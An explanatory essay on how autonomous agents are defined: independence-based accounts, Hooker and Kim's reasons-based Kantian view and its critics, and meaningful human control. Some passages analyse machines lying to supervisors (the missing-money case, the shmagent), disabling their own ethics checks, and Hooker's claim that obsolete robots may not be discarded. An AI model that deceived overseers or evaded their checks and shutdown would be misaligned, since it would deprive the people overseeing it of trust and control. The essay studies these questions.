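# Defining autonomous agents by their response to reasons and human interests, and analysing one agent as many

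## What "autonomous agent" usually means, and the two proposed changes

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal, without a person directing each step. The term covers robots, self-driving cars, some simple software and, more recently, programs that connect a large language model (a system trained on text to produce more of it) to tools for browsing the web, running code or sending messages. People and animals also fit most versions of the definition. Computer scientists argued over the definition in the 1990s, when software agents were new, and never agreed on one, but the competing versions all involve independence. Two later proposals would change this account. One makes autonomy depend on how well an agent responds to reasons, and the other treats a single agent as a system of several agents.

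### Four definitions

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, reviewed ten definitions before offering their own. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in doing so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and after one run it sits idle until someone calls it again. A spell checker that corrects text as the user types might well qualify. A thermostat also qualifies, which Franklin and Graesser accept for the sake of having a definition. The requirement that the agenda be the system's "own" is weaker than it sounds, since a designer may have supplied the goals.

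*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) is stricter about where goals come from. In its scheme, everything is an object, and an object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, no matter whose. A cup is the drinker's agent while it holds coffee, and becomes just an object again when it stands unused on the table. An autonomous agent generates its own goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals. Greed, for example, may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Another example is a factory robot with a drive to fit tyres and a "hunger" for electrical power. When its battery runs low, it stops fitting tyres and adopts the goal of recharging without being told to. Someone still had to build in the hunger, so this account is closer to Franklin and Graesser's than it first appears.

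*A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) defines an autonomous system as one that can act without intervention from humans or other agents and that controls its own actions and internal state. Thermostats are autonomous by this definition, but they are not agents, because an agent must also be flexible. A flexible system responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents and people when it needs to.

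Russell and Norvig give another definition in *Intelligent Agents*, from the standard textbook. They count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators, and they measure its autonomy by how far it relies on its own percepts instead of its designer's prior knowledge. Their example of low autonomy is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before coming out to fetch it. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. The wasp is following a plan supplied by evolution and cannot learn that the plan is failing.

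So the four accounts differ on what an agent must be independent of: somebody's intervention, somebody else's goals or the designer's knowledge. None of the accounts requires the goals to be good. Russell and Norvig come closest to requiring that an agent change course when it has reason to, but the learning they want is about how to do well by a performance measure, a standard of success that the designer typically chooses. They point out that a cleaning robot scored on the amount of dirt it picks up could do best by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, which would be perfectly rational by that measure.

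### Why independence has lasted

Defining autonomy as independence has much in its favour, above all that researchers can observe independence in behaviour. They can count how often a system stops for help, or time how long it runs alone, without first settling what goes on inside it.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Luck and d'Inverno at first held that autonomy either exists or does not. In a later chapter, *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe kept this absolute notion but also allowed for variable autonomy, as a practical matter of how much control an agent has. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, takes autonomy to be control over oneself and separates a mild sense from a full one. A system is mildly autonomous if people cede it a significant degree of control in some domain, as they do with a self-driving car. A fully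 autonomous system would arrive at its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience and evidence, which is far more than the engineers' definitions require.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the most fully developed scale for current systems. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement, and it names each level after the role left to the user. Its running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

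| User's role | What the agent does | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests search terms, summaries or code as the user works | Plans and drives the whole job |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes on some of the tasks | Edits the plan, does other tasks, can take over at any point |
| Consultant | Plans and does the work, stopping to ask for advice | Sends feedback and new directions, but may have no way to take over |
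| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential step | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| Observer | Does everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The same model with the same tools can operate at any of the five levels, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. To measure an agent's autonomy, they suggest that an evaluator first run it on a set of tasks with no help, then allow approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level.

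Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also measured independence in ordinary use, by timing how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Time is a rough proxy for independence because a faster model does the same work in less time. Newer users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%, though they also interrupted it more often.

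A further advantage of these definitions, though it can look like a defect, is that they apply whether or not an agent's goals are good. Franklin and Graesser count computer viruses as software agents, and a bank robber is no less autonomous than a bank clerk on Luck and d'Inverno's account. This is useful to anyone who has to describe a dangerous system before deciding what to do about it, because people who disagree about whether its goals are good can still agree on how much it does unsupervised.

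Wheeler uses cars to illustrate a dilemma about risk. A car that must consult a human before it classifies an object or brakes is not driving itself, so the benefit is lost, but one that need not do so exposes its passengers and everyone else on the road to its mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At successive levels, the model picks between branches of the program, chooses which tools to run and with what inputs, decides whether to carry on to another step, and finally writes and runs new code. They considered how benefits and risks change across these levels for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that greater autonomy can help or harm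 efficiency. Risks to safety and security grow as the model gains control, and most sharply at the top level, because below it developers control what code the agent can reach and can block a dangerous route. They conclude that people should build semi-autonomous systems but not fully autonomous ones. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error.

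This argument draws on product literature, earlier research and historical cases, and the claim that risk rises with autonomy needs a qualification. When Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions separately for risk and autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10, the two scores often diverged. Routine automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. The harm an action can do depends heavily on what the agent is handling. It is safer to claim only that, for a given task and given powers, less human control leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake. Even then, a nominal check may add little protection. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that needs only one simple approval to start generating revenue carries risks close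 to those of an agent that needs none.

The working definition of autonomy is still independence. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an August 2026 report for the Australian government, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. Current writers who mention reasons tend to associate them with agency instead. Feng and colleagues treat reasons as part of agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which they distinguish from autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues note that philosophers usually explain agency as a capacity to act for reasons, doubt that AI systems have the mental states this involves, and speak of autonomy partly to avoid the question.

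### Reasons, preferences, interests and parts

Both proposals rely on a few terms from philosophy and decision theory, most of which can be explained using an imaginary software assistant that books travel.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves anyone to act. A traveller's nut allergy is a normative reason to order a different meal, even if nobody has told the assistant about it. A motivating reason is a consideration that does move someone to act. If the assistant orders the nut-free meal because it is cheaper, its motivating reason is price, and the meal is safe for the traveller only by luck. Greed, in Luck and d'Inverno's example, is a motivating reason, because it explains why the robber robs but leaves open whether anything justifies the robbery. Whether software has motivating reasons at all is disputed. MacDermott, Belardinelli and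 colleagues offer one way to make the idea precise. They use a formal model of causes and decisions to define an AI agent's intention in terms of the reasons for which it chooses its decision.

A preference is a ranking of options, which people may state or others may infer from their choices. If a traveller takes the window seat whenever it costs the same as the aisle seat, he prefers the window. An interest is what is good for a person, which can differ from what the person prefers or asks for. If the traveller is prone to blood clots, the aisle seat may be in his interest because it is easier to get up and walk from there.

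A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. For an action *a*, one multiplies the utility *u* of each possible outcome *o* by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*)

Suppose the assistant assigns a utility of 7 to an expensive direct flight, 10 to a cheap trip on which the traveller makes the connection, and 0 to one on which the traveller misses it. It will book the cheap trip if the chance of making the connection is 80%, which gives that trip an expected utility of 8, and the direct flight if the chance is 60%, which lowers the cheap trip's expected utility to 6. The formula doesn't specify where the numbers come from. They could reflect the traveller's preferences, the traveller's interests or the airline's profits.

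A subagent is a part of an agent that can itself usefully be described as having goals and choosing among options. Franklin and Graesser's example is Sumpy, a program that maintains a file system. One subagent moves through the files, another compresses them, another makes backups, and another puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. Some of these can suppress what others are doing, but Franklin and Graesser still count the suppressed subagents as autonomous, just as a person in jail is still autonomous despite having lost some freedom of movement. A layered program is unlikely to divide into subagents if only its lowest layer senses and only its highest layer acts, because no single layer does both, as an agent must.

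A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact or, in Reid and colleagues' definition, can affect what the others do or know. Three booking assistants negotiating a meeting date for three travellers are one example. Such a system may or may not also be an agent itself. Franklin and Graesser count Sumpy as an agent, but not a group of scheduling programs that disbands once it has fixed a meeting, because the group does not persist.

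### The two proposals

One proposal ties autonomy to reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. Some defenders, including John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, offer this as a definition of autonomy because they think the usual definitions require too little. Others don't redefine the word but hold that a system is fit to act unsupervised only if its conduct responds to the reasons of the people it affects. A robot that brings a patient's pills on schedule without being asked is autonomous by the usual standard. Under this proposal, it also matters whether the robot would withhold a dose that had become harmful. Human interests are relevant because the harm is a reason against giving the dose, even if the patient requests it. Defining autonomy this way makes the term less neutral. It would exclude a machine that runs for days without responding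 to reasons, which is the kind of system Mitchell and colleagues fear most, and withholding the word "autonomous" would not make that machine safer.

The other proposal is to analyse one agent as a multi-agent system, perhaps a committee, whose subagents have aims of their own, and to explain what the whole does by how they interact. The usual definitions give an agent an agenda, and decision theory gives it one utility function, as if it had a single will. The idea of analysing one agent as many has roots in robotics, where Rodney Brooks built machines out of layers that each sense and act, and in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985), which explains intelligence through many small "mental agents". Franklin and Graesser suspect that many of Minsky's agents would fail their test for an autonomous agent. For them, as for Russell and Norvig, calling something an agent is a way of analysing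 it, and is justified only if it is useful.

The idea of defining agents by their response to reasons and human interests arose mainly in philosophy and ethics. The idea of analysing one agent as many arose separately in robotics, computer science and theories of the mind, and the two literatures still have little to do with each other. Neither idea implies the other, since a system with a single aim might respond well to reasons and a group of subagents might respond to none. Combining them does raise one difficulty. Minsky held that each of his mental agents does only some simple thing that needs no thought, and if that is true of an agent's parts, any capacity to respond to reasons has to belong to the whole.

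## Autonomy as acting on coherent reasons

The boldest version of the first proposal holds that a truly autonomous machine cannot behave unethically. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) argue that it is a mistake to equate autonomy with independence, and they quote the definitions of Franklin and Graesser and of Luck and d'Inverno as examples. They point out that a caregiver robot that is merely independent might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They compare this idea of autonomy to that of a child who says that 2 + 2 is 5 and insists that this is his autonomous choice. They argue that the child has misunderstood autonomy, as has a student who says she autonomously considers it ethical to harm the innocent. Their alternative comes from deontology, the ethical tradition associated with Immanuel Kant that judges an act by the principle behind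 it rather than by its results.

### From reasons to ethics

Hooker and Kim define autonomous action as behaviour that can be explained both by its causes and by reasons the agent could give for it. All behaviour has causes, whether in nerves, chemistry or circuits. A mosquito's bite has only this kind of explanation, because nobody can reasonably suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. The same is true of a person's hiccups. But if she holds her breath to stop them because people have often told her that it works, she is acting, even though her brain also caused her to do it. Hooker and Kim hope that this definition avoids the problem of free will. Circuits may determine everything a machine does, but physical causes also determine what people do, and people still act for reasons.

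Reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, but they don't have to be good. A driver may take a detour to avoid a safe bridge because she once crashed there and crossing it makes her nervous. That is a coherent explanation. If the memory caused the detour but she had no reason to offer for it, the detour would not be an action.

The universality of reasons connects autonomy to ethics. This is the assumption that whether a reason justifies an action cannot depend on who has the reason. If convenience justifies one person's lie, it justifies everyone's, so someone who lies for convenience is choosing that policy for everybody. But if everybody did this, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. Hooker and Kim regard this as a contradiction in the liar's reasons. Since contradictory reasons can't explain anything, they conclude that the lie was mere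 behaviour. Ethical principles are just conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so no autonomous action can violate them.

They leave some premises undefended and invite readers to accept the idea of two explanations and see what follows from it. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, a later restatement, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) say they are not trying to convince anyone that ethical principles can come from the logical structure of action.

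### The principles

The generalization principle allows an action only if the agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone who had them did the same thing. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, put this into logical notation. They write an "action plan" as C(*a*) ⇒ A(*a*), which means that agent *a* takes conditions C to be sufficient reason for action A. The plan is generalizable only if

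◇P( C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*( C(*x*) ⇒ A(*x*) ) )

The diamond means that *a* can rationally believe what follows, P means that it is physically possible, and the last part means that every agent *x* adopts the same plan. Suppose a shopper steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, shops would lock their watches up, and he could no longer get away with it. He can't rationally believe that he still could, so his plan fails the test.

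This principle doesn't rule out every lie. Workers in the Amsterdam building where Anne Frank's family was hiding told the police they didn't know where the family was. They wanted to avoid tipping off the police, and would have succeeded even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them. Hooker's *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), an earlier solo version of the argument, used a similar case to answer the complaint that a Kantian machine could not lie to protect a refugee.

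A separate principle, respect for autonomy, forbids an agent to adopt a plan if rationality requires it to believe that the plan interferes with another agent's plan. The argument for this also relies on universality. An agent that interferes with another for certain reasons must accept that the other could have the same reasons to interfere with it. It has then endorsed having its own plans frustrated, and so, in Hooker and Kim's view, has decided not to do what it decides to do.

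Whether an action interferes with a plan depends on the plan's conditions. A pedestrian who sets out to cross the road to a bus stop presumably intends to cross if no cars are coming. A robot that drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed uses force but doesn't interfere with her plan. Informed consent relies on the same idea. A patient who signs a release before surgery has changed his travel plans to "travel next month if there are no complications", so a robotic surgeon does not interfere with that plan if complications arise. Consent counts only if giving it is itself a coherent plan.

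Finally, the interference principle permits coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour, on the grounds that such behaviour is not an exercise of agency. A robot may grab the arm of someone about to steal a phone, but it may not lock a man in a closet to stop him from cheating on his taxes, because doing so would also prevent him from doing many ethical things.

### The ambulance and the nursing home

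All of these tests apply to an agent's reasons, so someone has to state those reasons correctly. Suppose a designer programs a self-driving ambulance to use its siren and lights on routine trips whenever this would save time. If all ambulances did so, other drivers would ignore them and the siren would no longer save time, so the plan fails. But the designer could instead write many narrow rules, each for one route at one hour of the day. Each rule would pass, because it would apply so rarely that drivers would still make way even if every ambulance followed it, but together the rules would produce the same behaviour as the plan that failed.

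Hooker and Kim reply that the narrow "if" clauses obscure the designer's real reason. The hour and the route matter only for finding the quickest way. The purpose of the siren is to deliver patients sooner, and that is the reason to test. Their 2018 paper formally requires a plan to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning. If C ⇒ A is someone's plan, and C′ is a narrower set of conditions that implies C, then C′ ⇒ A is not that person's plan. In the paper's example, a human ambulance driver puts on the siren because heavy traffic is making him late for an appointment with his boss. If he would do the same when engine trouble made him late to collect his children from day care, then the boss and the traffic are not essential to his reasons. His real reasons are that being on time is important, that he will otherwise be late and that he can get away with using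 the siren.

We can find the agent's real reason by asking what it would do if the details were different. This works for the ambulance because the designer split one purpose into pieces. It works less well for a machine whose behaviour really is patchy. Training might leave an ambulance with a habit of misusing its siren only on one route on Tuesday mornings. No broader plan describes what it does, so the narrow rule is the most general one available, and it passes. Hooker and Kim could say that such a habit has no reason behind it, but then they need a way to tell a very specific reason from a mere cause.

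Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, handles the problem by leaving conditions out. In Olson's logic a maxim, Kant's word for the principle on which someone acts, contains only an action and a purpose. Karli, for example, makes a false promise to repay her friend Jan in order to get money to travel. A fixed procedure replaces the names with variables to produce a universal law:

∀*a*₁ : Wills(*a*₁, HasTravelMoney(*a*₁)) → ∃*a*₂ : Does(*a*₁, falsePromise(*a*₂))

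In words, everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. Jan would not believe Karli in such a world, so her promise would not get her the money. Olson omits conditions because people can tailor them to get the verdict they want, but hopes to find a safe way to add them back. Until then, the logic can distinguish an emergency from an errand only if the difference is included in the purpose.

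Hooker and Kim's other main example is a robot that gives out medication in a nursing home. They adapted it from Michael and Susan Anderson, who built systems that learn ethical rules from ethicists' verdicts. The robot has instructions to tell the nursing staff if a patient refuses her medicine, but one patient who refuses wants it to keep quiet. In the Andersons' version, where the medicine would only make her more comfortable, telling the staff scores +1 for benefiting the patient and −2 for violating her autonomy. Silence scores −1 and +2, so it is the right choice. Hooker and Kim disagree, because telling the staff neither forces her to take the medicine nor stops her from doing anything else. They consider her wish for secrecy only a desire, whereas the autonomy principle protects plans.

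The verdict changes if the medicine keeps her from becoming disoriented and the staff confine disoriented patients to the building, away from the busy streets. If she plans to go out anyway and has a coherent reason for taking the risk, reporting her refusal interferes with that plan. The robot may then report it only if she gave informed consent to a policy of reporting refusals when she voluntarily entered the home. Hooker and Kim add in the 2018 paper that her consent is valid only if the staff make sure she understands the consequences and she has realistic alternatives to consenting.

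The autonomy principle thus takes little account of either preferences or interests. The patient's preference for secrecy has no weight until it becomes part of a plan, and her interest in staying safe does not by itself entitle the robot to interfere. But the principle also prevents benefits to other people from outweighing her plans. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that gets an innocent manager sent to prison to please the media and raise its share price. If this benefits ten thousand people by one point each, the Andersons' system can forbid it only by scoring the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 or lower. If it benefits one shareholder by one point, −2 is enough. It is hard to see why the manager's autonomy should be worth so much more in the first case.

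### What the view asks of a machine

A machine could follow rules that pass these tests without being autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense. In 2018 they treated the human programmer as the agent, and the principles as limits on the rules that the programmer may put into the machine. An autonomous machine would write its own action plans, so it would have to supply the reasons in them. If a neural network, a program that learns patterns from data, directs an ambulance to use its siren, the network's output is a cause of what the ambulance does, like the memory that steers a driver away from a bridge. To be autonomous, the machine must also produce a reason for the action it chooses, and that must be the real reason. Today's language models may or may not give their real reasons.

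Hooker gives the example of a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust, that washing dishes would make the rust worse, and that the mechanic who found it advised staying away from water until he could apply a coating. Hooker argues that if the owner can routinely have such conversations with the robot, the owner can rationally regard it as an agent, even while knowing its program well enough to predict everything it does. The robot doesn't need to have feelings or explain each movement of its arms.

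The machine must also test its reasons by working out what would happen if everyone acted on them. Kim and colleagues use both logic and observation for this test. Logic turns a plan into a proposition that must be true for the plan to be ethical, and observation helps show whether it is true. For instance, asking shopkeepers how they would respond to widespread theft provides evidence about the plan to steal a watch. Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a system that makes ethical decisions must consist of explicit rules.

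McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, objected that machines could not judge what it is rational to believe, or imagine a world in which everyone follows the same plan. This objection is weaker now that language models carry out such thought experiments in words. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that these models can form maxims that take account of the morally relevant details of a situation, which people need practical judgment to do.

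A more traditional Kantian objection is that no machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense. Benossi and Bernecker (2022), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, hold that robots could not meet his standards for moral agency. Sanwoolu agrees, because a machine's rules come from its programming and data, whereas Kant's agent gives the moral law to itself. Hooker and Kim would answer that nature and society shape people's reasons too. That reply is fair, but it leaves them with something weaker than Kantian autonomy, and they may not need the word "autonomy" for it. Sanwoolu thinks that a machine can use Kant's universal law as a test without being a moral agent. Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, objects that talk of autonomy in the moral sense brings the unsolved problem of free will into discussions of machines.

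### Orthonomy

Hooker and Kim note that their view resembles one that the philosophers Philip Pettit and Michael Smith set out in a 1996 article, "Freedom in Belief and Desire". Pettit and Smith also separate independence from responsiveness to reason. They call responsiveness to reason "orthonomy", meaning rule by what is right rather than rule by oneself. An orthonomous person can recognise what she ought to believe and desire, and can adjust her beliefs and desires to match. A person can fall short in belief, for example if she reads that a bridge is cracked but cannot stop believing it safe, or in desire, if she knows that another drink would be bad for her but cannot help wanting it.

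Hooker and Kim call their idea of autonomy somewhat similar to orthonomy and leave a detailed comparison aside. The main difference is that they look for consistency among an agent's reasons, which they say need not be good, while orthonomy involves getting the reasons right. An agent that could only ever pursue consistent but worthless aims would therefore not have orthonomy. This makes orthonomy harder to test for, because someone has to say which reasons are right. But it allows that someone may act on coherent reasons and still act wrongly, which Hooker and Kim have to deny.

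### Harmful plans that pass

McDonald offers two cases in which a policy satisfies all the principles but is still wrong. In "Veer", everyone travels in self-driving cars, and when a crash seems inevitable, a car may swerve into pedestrians to save its passengers, provided there are fewer pedestrians than passengers. Everyone can follow this policy at once, it saves the most lives and everyone has agreed to it. McDonald thinks it treats the pedestrians merely as a means to saving the passengers, which Kant forbade. This is not obvious, because the car needs the space where the pedestrian is standing but gains nothing from the pedestrian. People who expect to be passengers as often as pedestrians might also reasonably choose a rule that makes them all safer.

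In "Lock", a buyer accepts a contract under which the car stays locked unless the driver is going to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. This is a more convincing example of a wrong that people could agree to. Hooker and Kim might say that consenting to such a contract is not a coherent plan, but McDonald thinks the contract passes the only tests of coherence they give.

Indifference to others is a simpler counterexample. Suppose a person plans never to help anyone in need. Kant granted that a world in which everyone did this is possible, but objected that nobody could rationally will it. McDonald points out that the generalization principle tests only whether such a world is possible, so indifference passes. Hooker and Kim can rule it out with a utilitarian principle, which appears in the 2018 and 2021 papers but not the 2019 one. It requires an agent to choose, from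 the actions that satisfy the other principles, one that it can rationally believe creates at least as much total utility as any alternative. Hooker derives this principle from universality as well, arguing that anyone who values happiness for its own sake must value it in everybody.

But that only follows for an agent that values happiness. Sanwoolu retells Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and much of the universe into them. By Hooker's reasoning, this machine is committed to valuing paperclips no matter who makes them. Its plan would still work if others adopted it, because more machines would make more paperclips.

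That leaves the autonomy principle, which certainly forbids turning people into paperclips, since this interferes with all their plans. But the argument for the principle can fail for a machine that wants only paperclips. The argument was that an agent that violates the autonomy of others contradicts itself by endorsing the violation of its own. This machine could consistently endorse being melted down if that would yield more paperclips. All its plans would contain that exception, just as the pedestrian's plan to cross the road contained an exception for oncoming cars.

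In 2018 Hooker and Kim gave a slightly different argument for the principle. They said that an agent legislates for everyone, and that a set of rules for everyone is rational only if no rule interferes with another. This is too strong as it stands. McDonald imagines two party guests who both want the last slice of brie. Whoever reaches it first thwarts the other and does nothing wrong. Hooker and Kim could reply that the slower guest planned to take the slice only if it was still there. But a kidnapper could equally say that his victim planned to walk home only if nobody stopped her. The principle needs an account of which exceptions belong in a plan, and that is difficult to give without already knowing which kinds of interference are wrong.

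The tests also permit some behaviour that would worry anyone supervising a machine. The workers in Amsterdam were permitted to lie because they only wanted to withhold information, and they would succeed in that whether or not anyone believed them. For the same reason, a machine passes the generalization test if it knows where some missing money went but tells its supervisors it doesn't, simply to keep them from finding out. Hooker and Kim would have to object to something else, perhaps how the money went missing.

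The account has another gap in how it treats risk. Kim and colleagues describe a driver who can avoid a pedestrian only by braking hard with another car close behind. They argue that braking does not violate the autonomy of the driver behind, because one can rationally believe that it is possible for him to avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. Braking is probably the right choice, but the same reasoning would excuse almost any danger short of certain harm, and only the utilitarian principle would then forbid recklessness.

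### Whether the definition makes anyone safer

Even when a plan does fail the tests, the agent may still have acted. Karli made her false promise because she wanted money and expected Jan to believe her. That explains the promise perfectly well, even though the trick wouldn't work if everyone tried it. Wanting the money is her motivating reason, but universality applies to normative reasons. If her need for money justifies lying, it justifies lying for anyone with the same need. But Karli may not think anything justifies her lie. Hooker and Kim's argument starts from reasons that explain behaviour and ends with a condition on reasons that justify it, so it needs the two kinds of reason to be the same.

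Kim and colleagues make them the same by stipulation. They define an agent's reasons as considerations that the agent consciously uses to justify a choice, as opposed to psychological motives. This repairs the argument but leads to the strange conclusion that people who carefully plan a theft or a fraud are not exercising agency when they carry it out.

Hooker accepts that all actions are ethical and also gives up the idea of responsibility. When a robot misbehaves, he sees no need to decide whether the robot or its designer is to blame. He thinks people should ask what will produce better behaviour, which may mean repairing the robot, or making its manufacturer pay even if the manufacturer took every precaution. He writes that some machines that people try to make autonomous will turn out to be "clever scoundrels", as some children do, and that people must install safeguards against malfunction.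 Those safeguards have to work against any independent machine, whether or not it counts as autonomous by his definition.

The definition affects what people may do to a machine. If a household robot does nothing but destroy furniture, Hooker would let its owner lock it in a closet. If it destroys furniture between chores, he thinks the owner should install a fix that stops only the destruction. The owner may switch it off for repairs, because a fully autonomous robot would consent to them, but may not throw it away when it becomes obsolete. Hooker foresees a growing population of outdated machines that nobody can ethically get rid of. He allows broader restraint if the machine would have restrained its owner to the same degree in the same circumstances. Even so, an operator who suspects that something is seriously wrong with a machine, but cannot yet tell which of its plans are bad, may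 need to shut it down before investigating.

Hooker and Kim anticipate the complaint that they offer no engineering solution, and reply that the first step is a better concept of autonomy. Current laws and standards define autonomous vehicles and weapons by their independence, and Hooker and Kim recommend that policymakers ensure independent machines have true autonomy too. This is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on redefining the word, since a regulator could require independent machines to act on coherent reasons and still call the ones that fail to do so autonomous.

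### An agent that does not care

Suppose a machine understands the whole argument and goes on lying. Hooker and Kim can tell it that its reasons are incoherent and that it is therefore not really acting, but that may not matter to it. The philosopher David Enoch raised this objection against constitutivists, who try to base ethics on what it takes to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being that is as much like an agent as possible but lacks the features that make something an agent. If there is no reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, he argued, then the requirements of agency can't settle what anyone ought to do.

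Constitutivists have replies. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides overestimate the objection because they misunderstand what gives the norms of agency their authority. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. If these replies succeed, they save the claim that agents ought to follow the norms of agency, but they do not ensure that a given machine will be an agent and not a shmagent. Hooker writes that an ethical machine will not reprogram itself to get round ethics, because that would be unethical. This is true of a machine that already does what ethics requires, but someone would still have to build such a machine.

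Designers could, however, build a machine to check its plans against Hooker and Kim's principles whether or not it has any reason to want to. The principles would then guide the designers, as they did in the 2018 paper, and the machine's indifference would matter only if it could disable the check.

The designers would still need to know what the principles require in a particular case. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, says Kantian views face a problem because nobody can derive determinate norms from agency alone. Hooker and Kim's examples support this. Whether a robot may report a patient depends on what the patient plans to do, and whether an ambulance may use its siren depends on how other drivers would respond. The machine's reasons must be coherent in both cases, but what coherence requires it to do depends mostly on the people it affects.

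## Autonomy that tracks human reasons

A machine might also respond to the reasons of the people around it. On one view, people may leave a system unsupervised only if its behaviour would change when their reasons changed. Hooker and Kim require a machine to have coherent reasons of its own, whereas this view starts from the older question of when people are responsible for what they do.

### Fischer and Ravizza on responsibility

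In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. This depends on the mechanism that produced the action, which might be ordinary deliberation or an overwhelming craving, and not on whether earlier causes determined her choice. The mechanism must be her own and must respond moderately well to reasons.

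Responding to reasons takes two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to act on them. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. He recognises the reason to go out, but his phobia stops him from acting on it.

Fischer and Ravizza ask for moderate responsiveness because the alternatives give the wrong results. Requiring people to act on every sufficient reason would excuse nearly all wrongdoers, including a thief who knows she shouldn't steal. Requiring only that some imaginable reason would have moved a person would hold people responsible even if they were badly out of touch with reality, as long as one bizarre reason would have stopped them. Under the compromise, as Veluwenkamp (2022) summarises it in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons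 in many circumstances, but need only lead her to act on them in some. Fischer and Ravizza ask for so little reactivity because they think that someone who can act on one good reason to do otherwise can also act on others.

The mechanism must be her own, which rules out brainwashing and similar manipulation. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly judge her for them. If she tosses a coin to decide an important matter, for example, she is still responsible for the outcome.

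This standard is lenient because it was meant for deciding who is responsible. A person who usually ignores good reasons to stop may still deserve blame when she doesn't stop. Meeting the standard doesn't justify leaving a machine unsupervised, because the machine could ignore good reasons to stop just as often.

### Tracking and tracing

People began applying the idea to machines in a debate about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) credits the campaign group Article 36 with introducing the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase caught on partly because having a person "in the loop" guarantees little. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have no idea whether the attack is justified. However, the phrase didn't specify what makes control meaningful.

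*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends Fischer and Ravizza's account. It treats an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act, much as some philosophers hold that people think partly with tools outside their heads. The two conditions on a person's own mechanism then apply to people and machines together.

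Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. For a robot that brings a patient's pills, tracking would involve two conditional statements:

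- If the dose were safe, the robot would give it.
- If the dose were harmful, the robot would withhold it.

A robot that only follows a schedule satisfies only the first, although nobody would notice until a dose became harmful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking unless it includes cases where the reasons differed.

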